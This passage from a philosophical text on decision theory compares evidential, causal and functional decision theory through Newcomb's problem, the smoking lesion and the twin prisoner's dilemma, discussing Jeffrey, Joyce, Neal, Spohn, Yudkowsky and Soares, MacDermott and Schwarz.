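Even if Herrmann's condition is only necessary, it is a useful test of an input model. In Nora's survey model, her act depends only on her concern for health, so she cannot learn that the pill does nothing and put it back on the shelf. Her probability of taking the pill therefore does not track how desirable taking it is, and by Herrmann's condition, Nora as modeled does not control whether she takes it. A model of Nora making a decision has to include how her act would respond to what she learns about the pill, so it has to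 describe her decision procedure. This is a reason for the main response that does not depend on the dispute between EDT and CDT.

### When EDT can do without act probabilities

EDT multiplies utilities by P(S | A) and does not use P(A). Rabinowicz thinks an agent can have the first probability without the second, provided that her conditional probabilities would fit into some complete and consistent assignment. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already written in 1929 that someone can believe q to a certain degree given p without having a definite degree of belief in p. Levi agrees that a theory built on such probabilities is compatible with his thesis. Jeffrey's original framework conflicts with that thesis because it gives every proposition a probability.

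Whether EDT can avoid the problem this way depends on how the input model specifies the correlation. The usual version of Newcomb's problem gives the probability of each prediction given each choice, and EDT needs no other probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each choice. The calculation is the same whether the agent thinks she will probably take one box, thinks she probably won't, or has no opinion.

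Now suppose the model gives the predictor's record the other way round. Of the people it expected to take one box, 99% did so, and of those it expected to take both, 1% took one. These are probabilities of choices given predictions, and EDT needs the reverse. To get it, the agent needs a probability q that the predictor expected her to take one box:

P(million | one box) = 0.99q / (0.99q + 0.01(1 − q))

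The denominator is her probability for taking one box. If q is 0.5, the formula gives 0.99 and EDT recommends one box. If q is 0.00001, it gives about 0.00099. The probability of the million if she takes both boxes is then almost zero, so the difference between the two probabilities is just below the 0.001 that one-boxing requires, and EDT recommends both boxes. So if she has no probability for her own choice, the record is not enough for EDT to recommend either choice. Levi concludes that problems stated in this way are not proper decision problems. It seems enough to draw the milder conclusion that the record is not yet a complete input model for EDT.

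The smoking lesion comes with more figures than either theory needs. Susan's original model gave her a 0.8 probability of the lesion if she smokes, 0.2 if she refrains, and 0.5 overall. Together these imply that

P(smoke) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5,

so if she accepts all three, she has predicted her own choice whether she meant to or not. EDT uses only the first two figures. CDT uses only the third, and recommends smoking whatever its value. Either theory can therefore advise Susan without an act probability.

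CDT loses this advantage when no act is better in every state. Suppose that in Death in Damascus the prediction is 90% reliable whichever city the agent chooses. EDT needs only that figure. CDT needs the probability that Death is waiting in Damascus, and if the agent sets it at 0.7, her probability of going there must be (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. In this case the strong thesis, which seemed to threaten EDT, is a bigger problem for CDT. EDT has the same problem only if the conditional probabilities themselves change with how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act, as they do in Skyrms's model of deliberation.

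However, giving up act probabilities does not help Susan with the original figures. Even if she drops the 0.5 and refuses every bet on her own choice, she still has the 0.8 and 0.2 taken from other people, and with those figures she should not smoke, according to EDT.

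## Newcomb's problem and the claim that it is not a decision

Levi objected only to versions of Newcomb's problem that leave out a number needed to apply EDT, but Jeffrey came to reject the problem itself. He had invented the rule that recommends taking one box, and he tried for about ten years to amend it to recommend taking both before concluding that the agent in the story has nothing to decide.

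### Ratifiability

Jeffrey published his amendment, the ratifiability requirement that came up in John's case, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Under this requirement, an agent should choose only an act that she would still prefer once she was sure she had chosen it. The test treats deciding on an act and performing it as separate events. Suppose the agent is certain that she has decided to take one box. The predictor has probably foreseen this, so she is 99% sure that the million is there. If the predictor would not have foreseen a last-minute change of mind, the million is still 99% likely when she reaches for both boxes. Taking both then has an expected value of $991,000 and taking one has an expected value of $990,000, so her decision to take one box fails the test.

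If she is certain that she has decided to take both boxes, there is only a 1% chance that the million is there. Taking both then has an expected value of $11,000 and taking one has an expected value of $10,000, so the decision to take both passes Jeffrey's test. Jeffrey thus reached the same advice as CDT using only conditional probabilities.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor also anticipates changes of mind, reaching for both boxes is still a sign that the opaque box is empty, and one-boxing passes the test. So to apply the test, the agent has to know what caused the prediction. Joyce argued in 2007 that valid arguments from ratifiability take CDT for granted, and this need for causal knowledge suggests why they would.

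In a note to his later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey says that the criterion failed in certain cases. He revised it in 1988 and again in 1993, both times still treating Newcomb's problem as a decision, an assumption he abandons in the chapter.

### Jeffrey's argument that there is nothing to decide

Jeffrey starts from the way probabilities change while someone deliberates. In the earlier example, the student has a 0.8 chance of passing if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't. As he becomes more inclined to study, his probability of studying might rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises his probability of passing from 0.55 to 0.75. The 0.8 and the 0.3 stay the same throughout, but the probability that he studied, given that he passes, rises from about 0.73 to 0.96.

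Jeffrey calls this constancy "rigidity". It can show which of two correlated things a person regards as the cause, which the correlation alone cannot show because it is symmetrical. The probabilities of passing given each act stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts vary, so the student treats studying as promoting a pass. Jeffrey thinks that in a genuine decision the probabilities of the acts change first and those of the states follow.

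He complains that Newcomb's problem gives the agent too many fixed numbers. Suppose the story says that 99% of people who take both boxes find the opaque box empty, compared with 1% of those who take one. Suppose it adds that 99% of the people who faced an empty box took both. The odds that she takes both are then

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1,

so her probability of taking both is 0.5, and she cannot lean either way without contradicting the story. This complaint misses the usual version, which supplies only the first two figures. The third can then change as she makes up her mind, just as the student's reverse probability did.

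Jeffrey's better argument concerns which figures stay fixed. He illustrates it with a version of the smoking lesion that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, in which the common cause is a gene. A smoker gives herself a 0.3 probability of having the bad variant of the gene. In Jeffrey's figures, smokers with the bad variant have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, and those with the good variant have a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. Her probability of cancer is therefore:

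- If she continues: (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.62 ≈ 0.093.
- If she quits: (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.38 = 0.025.

Suppose she values escaping cancer at 100 if she continues and 95 if she quits, and getting cancer at 1 if she continues and 0 if she quits. These utilities reproduce Jeffrey's results. Quitting is better by 1.8, but continuing would be better by 4.2 if she were sure she had the bad variant, and by 4.96 if she were sure she had the good one.

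The probabilities 0.093 and 0.025 are not rigid. Both become 0.2 if she is sure she has the bad variant, and 0.01 if she is sure she has the good one. How strongly each variant inclines her to smoke stays fixed, so her probability of continuing, which starts at 0.62, can't rise above 0.9 or fall below 0.5 whatever she learns about the gene. Since she can never be sure that she will quit, or that she won't, Jeffrey denies that either act is an option for her. In his view, she is trying to discover how her mind "is already made up". He agrees that continuing would be wiser, but only as something she can hope for, as someone watching a coin toss can hope for heads.

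For Newcomb's problem, Jeffrey imagines an urn of tickets marked "one" or "both" in an unknown proportion. The agent draws a ticket that determines her choice, and the predictor draws one that determines the prediction. If she starts by treating every proportion as equally likely, the probability of the million is 2/3 if she takes one box and 1/3 if she takes both, so one-boxing is better by about $332,000. As she deliberates, her beliefs about the urn shift towards one extreme, and at stage *t* of Jeffrey's model the gap between the two probabilities is 1/(*t* + 3). The acts tie at stage 997, when the gap is 0.001, and taking both is better after that.

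This happens whichever extreme her beliefs approach. She may prefer both boxes while being about 99.9% sure that she will draw a ticket for one box, which is odd if she is supposed to be choosing. The oddity disappears if every ticket in the urn has the same mark, because the gap then stays at 1 and one-boxing is better up to the moment of choice. Jeffrey finds such a perfect correlation hard to believe.

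The smoker's predicament is at least familiar, since many people have quit smoking and started again. In Newcomb's problem, anyone can plainly take one box or both, yet the correlation requires something like the urn to determine which they take. Jeffrey compares the story to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs back to its starting point, in which each step looks sound but the whole can't exist.

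### Joyce's reply

Joyce's 2007 reply is that Jeffrey underestimates an agent's authority over the evidence about her own acts. Combined with the account of deliberation Joyce had given in 2002, it runs as follows:

1. The agent is sure that if she decides to take both boxes, she will take them. All her evidence about the act therefore comes through evidence about her decision.
2. Her beliefs about what she is deciding are self-fulfilling, so they supply evidence for themselves.
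3. This evidence is tied to the immediate cause of the act. It can therefore outweigh anything she knew beforehand, such as her genes or the predictor's record.
4. So while she deliberates, she may ignore her earlier evidence about what she is likely to do.

Joyce calls the last step the evidential autonomy thesis. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he restricts it to acts that the agent is now deliberating about and regards as depending entirely on her decision.

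On Joyce's account, the agent who is 99.9% sure that the urn will give her a ticket for one box can see that taking both boxes is better, decide to take them, and become certain that she will. She hasn't learned anything about the urn. The probability of her act has changed because she made up her mind, which is what Jeffrey said should happen in a genuine decision. Joyce concludes that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision and a counterexample to EDT.

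Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, groups Joyce with the philosopher David Velleman because both identify decisions with beliefs that an agent can justifiably form without being constrained by evidence. If these beliefs are intentions, as Liu and Price hold, Joyce's reply is close to common sense, because nobody needs evidence that she will do something before she can intend to do it.

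Joyce accepts Jeffrey's requirement that an agent must see the probabilities of her acts as depending on her deliberation, but denies that the correlation prevents this. He seems right about Newcomb's problem. His argument works less well for Fisher's smoker. Like the woman training for a marathon, the smoker can make a resolution just by deciding to today, but keeping it does not depend entirely on that decision.

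A further difficulty is what the agent believes about the million when she makes herself certain that she will take both boxes. She can keep her probability of the million given that act at 0.01, and so become 99% sure that the opaque box is empty. Or she can leave her opinion of the box unchanged, in which case her act is no longer evidence about it and EDT agrees with CDT. The philosopher Huw Price, whom Joyce quotes with approval, wrote in 1993 that an agent treats free acts as independent of everything except their effects, which suggests the second option.

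Joyce needs the first, since otherwise the case is not a counterexample to EDT. But then the conditional probabilities stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts vary, so by Jeffrey's test the agent is treating her choice as promoting what is in the box. Joyce can answer that the agent also has causal beliefs, and knows that her choice has no effect on the box. Jeffrey, however, wanted to recover causal beliefs from the way probabilities change, not take them as a separate input. Joyce therefore answers the objection that there is nothing to decide, but his claim that the decision refutes EDT will persuade only someone who allows causal beliefs into the input model.

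### Mackie and Slezak on whether the story is possible

Others thought the story itself was at fault. According to Neal, the philosopher J. L. Mackie held in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything the problem naturally seems to specify. Mackie also called the question of what to do "idle" if the agent's earlier character determines the choice, though he softened this for cases where character does not fully determine the choice and the predictor is not perfectly accurate.

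In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) argues that it is a mistake to search for a realistic mechanism, because the puzzle comes from its science fiction. On the usual causal account, an earlier brain state produces both the prediction and the choice. Slezak objects that if the predictor scans a state that precedes the decision, the agent could still decide otherwise, and a reliable predictor would have anticipated that. If it scans the state that constitutes the decision, a later event has to cause an earlier prediction.

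Slezak argues that the agent is playing a game against herself, with the predictor as a mirror. He describes the game in two sentences: "I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts" and "The demon predicts whatever I choose." Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which has the same form as the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

The contradiction comes entirely from the first sentence, which is not part of Newcomb's problem. The agent wants money and has no interest in proving the predictor wrong. Someone who always takes both boxes for the extra $1,000 is easy to predict, and no paradox results. The objection about brain states isn't decisive either. An earlier state can be good evidence of a decision without being that decision. When someone decides otherwise, the predictor has made a mistake, as Slezak's demon does 5% of the time.

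Slezak adds that a laboratory could imitate the demon, because scalp electrodes can detect preparation for an act about 400 milliseconds before the subject is conscious of deciding. Neal calls this ridiculous as a version of the problem. Participants must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box, and here they get less than half a second.

### A predictor that uses ordinary statistics

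The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged those who take the problem seriously to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal responds with a predictor that uses no future technology. It sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy, and it has data on how often people in each category take one box.

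Neal requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. In one of his examples there are two groups, here applied to 1,000 people:

| | People | Take one box | Take both | Predictor fills the box for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 40 | 760 | 13.9% |
| Group B | 200 | 110 | 90 | everyone |

If the predictor went with the majority in each group, it would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. By also filling the box for a random 13.9% of group A, it correctly predicts 77% of each, well above the 50.05% that Neal needs for EDT and CDT to disagree.

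He made up these proportions, so the 77% is not a measurement. The nearest thing to evidence is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions, although no such program existed. Of these participants, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

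Neal's predictor would have to lie to some people to find out how real people choose. It would claim a certain accuracy to a sample of people, fake the evidence for it, and record their choices. If it could not achieve that accuracy given those choices, it would claim a lower one to a new sample. Once it could achieve the accuracy it claimed, later participants could believe the claim on good evidence. Neal concedes that the process might never settle on an accuracy above 50.05%, but thinks this is unlikely. The scheme would be expensive and unethical, but not impossible in the way Escher's staircase is.

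It also weakens Jeffrey's case. In group B, 55% of people take one box, but each person can still think the matter over and choose. The figure describes the group, and it doesn't make each member's choice a gamble with a 55% chance of taking one box.

### Whether self-knowledge breaks the condition

Besides accuracy across a population, Neal requires that nothing a participant knows should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given her act. If Vera is a participant, then even after considering everything she knows about herself, she must give the predictor a 77% chance of being right if she takes one box, and the same chance if she takes both.

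The condition fails if she knows her group and how often the predictor fills the box for it. If she knows that she is in group B, she is already certain that the million is there, and she learns nothing from her choice. If she does not know her group, the condition holds exactly. Taking one box then makes it more likely that she belongs to group B, by just enough to give 77%. Neal thinks she could plausibly not know her group if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants.

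In between, he runs Bayesian calculations for a predictor with 70% accuracy. A participant who knows her group but not how its members choose should still expect 70% accuracy if the groups are the same size and she has no reason to think they differ. If her group is only a fifth of the population, the figure falls to about 63%. It can fall to 56% if she knows she has a trait that the predictor ignores and that only a fifth of people share.

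Neal treats such cases as departures from his condition, but they do not remove the conflict between the theories. EDT favours taking one box as long as the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers add up to more than 1.001. In his most lopsided example, a participant gives the predictor a 77% chance of being right if she takes one box and 29% if she takes both. These add up to 1.06, so EDT still favours one box, by about $55,000.

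The conflict does disappear when the agent already knows everything her act could reveal. In Neal's example, participants randomise their choices. Half take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly, so it is right 80% of the time. But once a participant has settled on 0.8, she knows that the predictor has filled the box, whatever her randomising device then tells her to do.

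Knowing one's own decision rule has the same effect, as it did for Susan in the mixed population. Suppose the 150 one-boxers in the table are exactly the people who follow EDT, and Vera knows she is one of them but not which group she is in. Her probability of getting the million is then 0.77 whichever act she supposes. Taking both boxes is worth $771,000 and taking one is worth $770,000, so EDT recommends taking both. As before, the table stops being true once the others reason in the same way.

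This is a problem for Neal because he says that a version of Newcomb's problem is not valid if his conditions fail for participants who follow one of the theories being tested. His reply to Eells, that not everyone reasons correctly, does not help, because Vera only has to know which rule she herself follows. Neal's condition can hold for people who are still working out how to choose, as most people would be, but not for someone who has settled on EDT and knows it.

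### Neal's case for taking both boxes

For participants who do meet the condition, Neal thinks it rational to take both boxes. The average winnings in the two-group example show what he has in mind:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall because most of them belong to group B, but within each group, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. The records of Ruth's patients showed the same kind of reversal.

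Neal leads up to this conclusion with an "impersonal" version in which the predictor fills the opaque box for every participant if most people in the population take one box, and for nobody otherwise. Vera learns only that either 80% or 20% of people take one box. If she thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical, then taking one box makes her 80% sure of the million, just as in the standard problem. But the objection that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers no longer applies, because they leave with $1,000 more whatever the majority does. If the majority take one box, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. If the majority take both, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing.

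In a realistic case, Vera will not know what links her choice to the prediction. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and perhaps reasoning. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks two-boxing would be clearly right for someone who learned the link, whatever it was. He infers that it is also right for someone who hasn't, and suspects that one-boxing appeals to people because they can't picture all the possible links.

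Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. Vera's act is evidence about the box only until she learns the link, so she faces different problems before and after, and they may have different answers. Anyone who assumes that the change makes no practical difference is already assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed is right that the inference does not refute EDT. But his reply requires accepting that Vera should leave $1,000 behind because doing so suggests that she is in group B, even though she knows that nothing she does can put her there.

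### Near-perfect prediction and the simulated participant

Statistics of this kind can't make a predictor almost infallible. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories, and estimating each one directly would mean observing hundreds of millions of people. Simplifying assumptions reduce the work, but once the attributes include the strengths of individual brain connections, every participant is in her own category. Neal concludes that a predictor could use such detail only if it knew how the brain works, and that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

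On a functionalist view, whether something is conscious depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. An accurate simulation of Vera would then be conscious and have the same experience of standing in front of two boxes. So when Vera deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the person who will collect the money or the simulation whose choice will determine the prediction. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in it.

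CDT can take this into account. Suppose she gives probability *s* to being the simulation and cares about the real participant's winnings either way. Taking one box then has an expected gain of $1,000,000 × *s* and an expected cost of $1,000 × (1 − *s*), so CDT recommends it whenever *s* is above about 0.001. If there is one simulation and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, the expected gain is $500,000 and the expected cost is $500. Neal adds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, she may do best to choose at random.

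He acknowledges that this may seem to violate the conditions of Newcomb's problem, and in one respect it does. In the standard story, the agent's choice has no effect on the opaque box, whereas Vera must allow that hers might. CDT and EDT then both recommend taking one box, so the version with a near-perfect predictor no longer distinguishes between them. Their agreement depends on the simulation being conscious and caring about someone else's winnings. If Vera is sure that she is not the simulation, CDT recommends taking both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

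## Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma with the decision procedure in the model

Neal's simulated participant changes Newcomb's problem by making Vera unsure who she is. Adding her decision procedure to the input model instead keeps the standard story, in which she is sure she is the person in front of the boxes. In the graph CDT normally uses, a disposition explains both the prediction and the act, but the agent sets only the act. If her decision has its own node in the graph, she can work out what would follow from setting that decision.

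### The decision as a cause of the prediction

Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) makes this change within CDT. Spohn had argued against act probabilities in 1977 and was a committed two-boxer for decades. He accepted the usual explanation that two-boxers end up poor because the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find it self-pitying.

His graph includes the agent's "decision situation", the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act. Eells had used a similar variable in 1982, but put it in a different place:

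- Eells: prediction ← earlier factor → decision → act
- Spohn: prediction ← decision → act

In Eells's graph, an agent who knows her decision learns nothing more about the earlier factor from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn removes the earlier factor and has the decision itself influence the predictor. Deciding on one box then causally raises the probability of the million, so CDT recommends it.

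Spohn compares two stories about smoking. In the first, familiar one, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so a smoker has no reason to stop. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. Someone who knows this has a reason not to have the desire, and therefore not to smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is like the second story, because the agent's state of mind has an effect that her act does not.

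The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, illustrates the idea better. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the money depends only on the scan. By noon she will have nothing to gain from drinking, and if she foresees this, it seems she can't form the intention. Spohn replies that before midnight she can decide to drink the toxin and not to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the scanner's reading and, the next day, the drinking.

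The scientist gives her until midnight to decide, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor has usually finished before the agent hears about the boxes. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as most people have always believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the matter. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The weakness is serious because an agent who discovers a commitment resembles Jeffrey's smoker, who is finding out how her mind is already made up. And if she has no such commitment, nothing she decides now can influence the prediction.

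Spohn also wants to recover an ordinary graph with only acts and states. Deleting the decision removes the common cause of the act and the prediction, so an arrow between them has to represent their correlation. If the arrow followed the order of time, it would run from the prediction to the act. CDT's intervention would then cut it, and CDT would again recommend two-boxing. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He explains that it represents a hidden common cause, not backward causation, and that when a decision has its effects makes no difference to the causal structure.

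The direction of that arrow settles the case. Even in Spohn's full graph, the decision screens off the act from the prediction, just as it does in Eells's. Taking one box comes out ahead only if the agent compares the decisions she could make, rather than the acts she could perform after a given decision. It is reasonable to treat decisions as her options, but a causal theorist who thinks her options are the acts of reaching for one box or both can reject this. So Spohn has shown that CDT recommends one box to an agent whose decision comes early enough to influence the predictor, but not that causal theorists in general should take one box.

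### The output of a procedure as a variable

FDT keeps CDT's intervention but doesn't require the decision to cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose the act *a* that maximises

E[U | do(F(P, G, x) = a)].

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. F(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure on those inputs. CDT sets the physical act, whereas FDT sets this output, and everything that depends on the output changes with it.

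The formula refers to itself, since the model contains a variable for the result of running the procedure on that same model. This is harmless, because the agent can name the output before knowing what it is. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that it is always possible to write a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees 7,336 on one can be confident that the other shows the same. If we suppose that the sum were different, we should suppose that both displays would be different too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, because if one buyer had chosen a green calculator, the other would still be pink.

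In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so FDT's graph has arrows from the procedure's output to both the act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" gives a 99% chance of the million, and setting it to "both" gives a 1% chance. FDT's expected values therefore match EDT's, but the agent calculates them by supposing different outputs rather than by treating her act as evidence.

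FDT recommends smoking in the lesion case because the lesion doesn't calculate what Susan will decide, so the model has no arrow from the procedure's output to the cancer. Since the lesion gives people a taste for smoking, Yudkowsky and Soares include two versions of the procedure, one for each utility function, and Susan doesn't know which she is running. Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. Setting the smoke-loving version's output to "smoke" leaves *p* unchanged and affects her act only if she is running that version, so smoking is better by 1,000*p* units, or 500 if *p* is one half.

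Even a follower of CDT has reason to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. If, before the predictor studied her, she could sign a contract to take one box, she would sign it, because signing would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would refuse a contract never to smoke, however early it took effect, because it would not protect her from cancer. This shows that the two problems differ even when they have the same probabilities and payoffs, though it doesn't show that she should take one box without a contract.

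A natural objection to FDT is that an agent who knows she follows it can work out that she will take one box, and so be 99% sure that the million is there. It seems that she should then take both boxes. By Jeffrey's ratifiability test, she should if the predictor could not foresee a change of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that supposing she takes both boxes requires supposing that her procedure outputs "both", and then the prediction would probably be different too. So she never compares the two acts with the contents of the box held fixed.

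This reply relies entirely on the graph. If the predictor ran a copy of the agent's reasoning, the arrow from the output to the prediction is easy to justify. It is harder to justify if the predictor used statistics about birthplace and brain volume, like Neal's, since only some of the people behind the statistics may have reasoned as the agent does. In that case, FDT's formula doesn't settle how much of the prediction depends on her output.

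### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A pair of exact copies seems to leave less room for doubt. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own money. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
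|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

CDT recommends defecting for the same reason it recommends taking both boxes. Neither prisoner can influence the other, and defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

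FDT sets the output of the reasoning the twins share. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it is "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so FDT recommends cooperating. EDT does too, because the agent's cooperation is evidence of her twin's. If the twins make the same choice with probability *r* whichever act she chooses, cooperating has the higher expected payoff under both theories when *r* is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for Newcomb's predictor.

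The case for cooperating is strongest when the twins have identical procedures, identical inputs and no randomness. They then never choose differently, so the agent can never get $1,001,000 or nothing. CDT's argument for defecting uses those two outcomes. To calculate what she would gain by defecting against a cooperating twin, the agent has to consider a case she knows can't occur.

A defender of CDT can answer that this knowledge comes from what both prisoners will do, and that an agent who asks what her act would bring about must hold her twin's choice fixed. Whatever her twin chooses, she gets $1,000 more by defecting. This answer is consistent, but it is harder to accept than in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer can say that someone else has already decided how much money to offer her. The twins face the same choice and reason the same way, and each gets only $1,000 because both accept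 this argument.

### Decision rules in a causal graph

MacDermott and colleagues put FDT, CDT and EDT into one kind of graph. A mechanised causal graph adds a second variable to each ordinary one. The second variable is the mechanism that determines the ordinary variable's probabilities given its causes. For an act, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule. Newcomb's problem then contains these links:

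- decision rule → act → money
- decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → money

In the graph, the way the predictor works depends on the agent's rule. This dependence explains why the prediction and the act match, so there is no need to add a vague disposition behind the choice.

If R is the decision rule, FDT maximises E[U | do(R = r)]. EDT still conditions on the act, and CDT still intervenes on it. Both also condition on whatever the agent has observed.

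When CDT sets the act, it cuts the arrow from the rule, so the act carries no information about the prediction. FDT sets the rule and leaves both paths to the money intact. It also doesn't condition on observations, which makes no difference here because the opaque box hides its contents. (Yudkowsky and Soares, strictly speaking, set what the rule outputs for the present observation, while MacDermott and colleagues simplify by setting the whole rule.)

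Writing the theories this way separates two features that FDT combines: choosing a rule instead of an act, and using a different notion of cause. An "updateless" version of EDT conditions on the rule, and an updateless version of CDT sets the rule in an ordinary causal graph.

| Theory | What the agent does to the model | Newcomb's problem | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Cooperate |
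| CDT | Sets the act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule, with physical causes | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule, with logical causes | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT is close to Spohn's proposal. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can examine the agent's rule, so changing the rule physically changes the prediction, and updateless CDT recommends taking one box. But the twins' rules have no physical influence on each other, so updateless CDT does not lead them to cooperate. This suggests that Spohn's graph would not lead them to cooperate either, since neither twin's decision causes the other's.

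### Physical and logical causes

MacDermott and colleagues use a version of the twin dilemma in which both prisoners run identical source code, which a compiler turns into the rule each follows. They distinguish two ways to understand an intervention on the agent's rule.

An intervention on the agent's decision procedure might change the physical result of compiling the code in her own room, so that her rule changes and her twin's stays the same. In this graph, the source code is a common cause of both rules, and the agent who sets hers should defect.

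The intervention might instead change how the shared source code compiles everywhere. The twin's rule then changes too, so the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to her twin's, and the agent should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical intervention because it acts on what the code compiles to, not on one machine that runs it.

EDT gives the same advice with either graph, because the agent's choice is evidence about her twin's choice whether a common cause or a logical link connects them. The difference between the graphs matters only to a theory that intervenes on them, as FDT does, so FDT needs more from its input model than EDT does.

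FDT also requires knowing what would happen if a piece of reasoning had a different result wherever it occurs, and nobody knows how to measure this. MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say how an agent could learn it, "even in principle". Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. By contrast, a randomised trial of acts can supply the numbers CDT needs, provided that the predictor does not foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could randomly assign decision rules and let the predictor examine them.

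An ordinary experiment cannot show what a logical intervention would do, because altering the code in one room is only a physical intervention. The experimenter could alter every copy, but she would first have to decide what counts as a copy. The twin's machine counts, a predictor's handwritten notes about the agent might, and a survey of people who often agree with the agent probably does not. Only the things she counts as copies will change, so the experiment reproduces the dependencies she assumed at the start.

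FDT puts the agent's own procedure into the input model more directly than any other theory, but it doesn't provide the information needed to build that model. The agent can supply this information by inspection for identical programs, but she has to guess for human beings who merely resemble each other.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute, because it needs only the observed relation between rules and outcomes. The only cases they know of where it disagrees with FDT are ones whose consistency philosophers question, such as the smoking lesion. The smoking lesion raises the reference class problem again. In the mixed population of smokers, the rule of smoking was correlated with the lesion, so an agent who doesn't know her own rule and conditions on it would refrain from smoking, as she would under ordinary EDT.

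### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the supposition at the centre of functional decision theory (FDT). If a procedure in fact outputs "one box", that is a mathematical truth about the procedure, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, an agent who follows FDT must suppose that the procedure outputs "both" instead. But when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the procedure output "both", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

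An agent who makes the false supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so her probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. Schwarz also asks what else she may keep fixed, such as whether a procedure that gave a different answer to this problem would still give the same answers to others. Without a rule for this, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some unrelated problem.

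Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. This is a good answer for an agent who hasn't finished her calculation, since she is uncertain about its result in the way mathematicians are uncertain about the conjecture. It helps less with their own ideal agent, who can be almost certain that she will take one box and must still suppose that she takes both.

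Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that the agent is the kind of person who takes both boxes. This isn't impossible, since there could be such a person. If its consequences are traced through physical causes, however, this supposition resembles setting the rule in updateless CDT, which recommends one box in Newcomb's problem but not cooperation with the twin. Connecting two machines that don't affect each other requires the impossible supposition.

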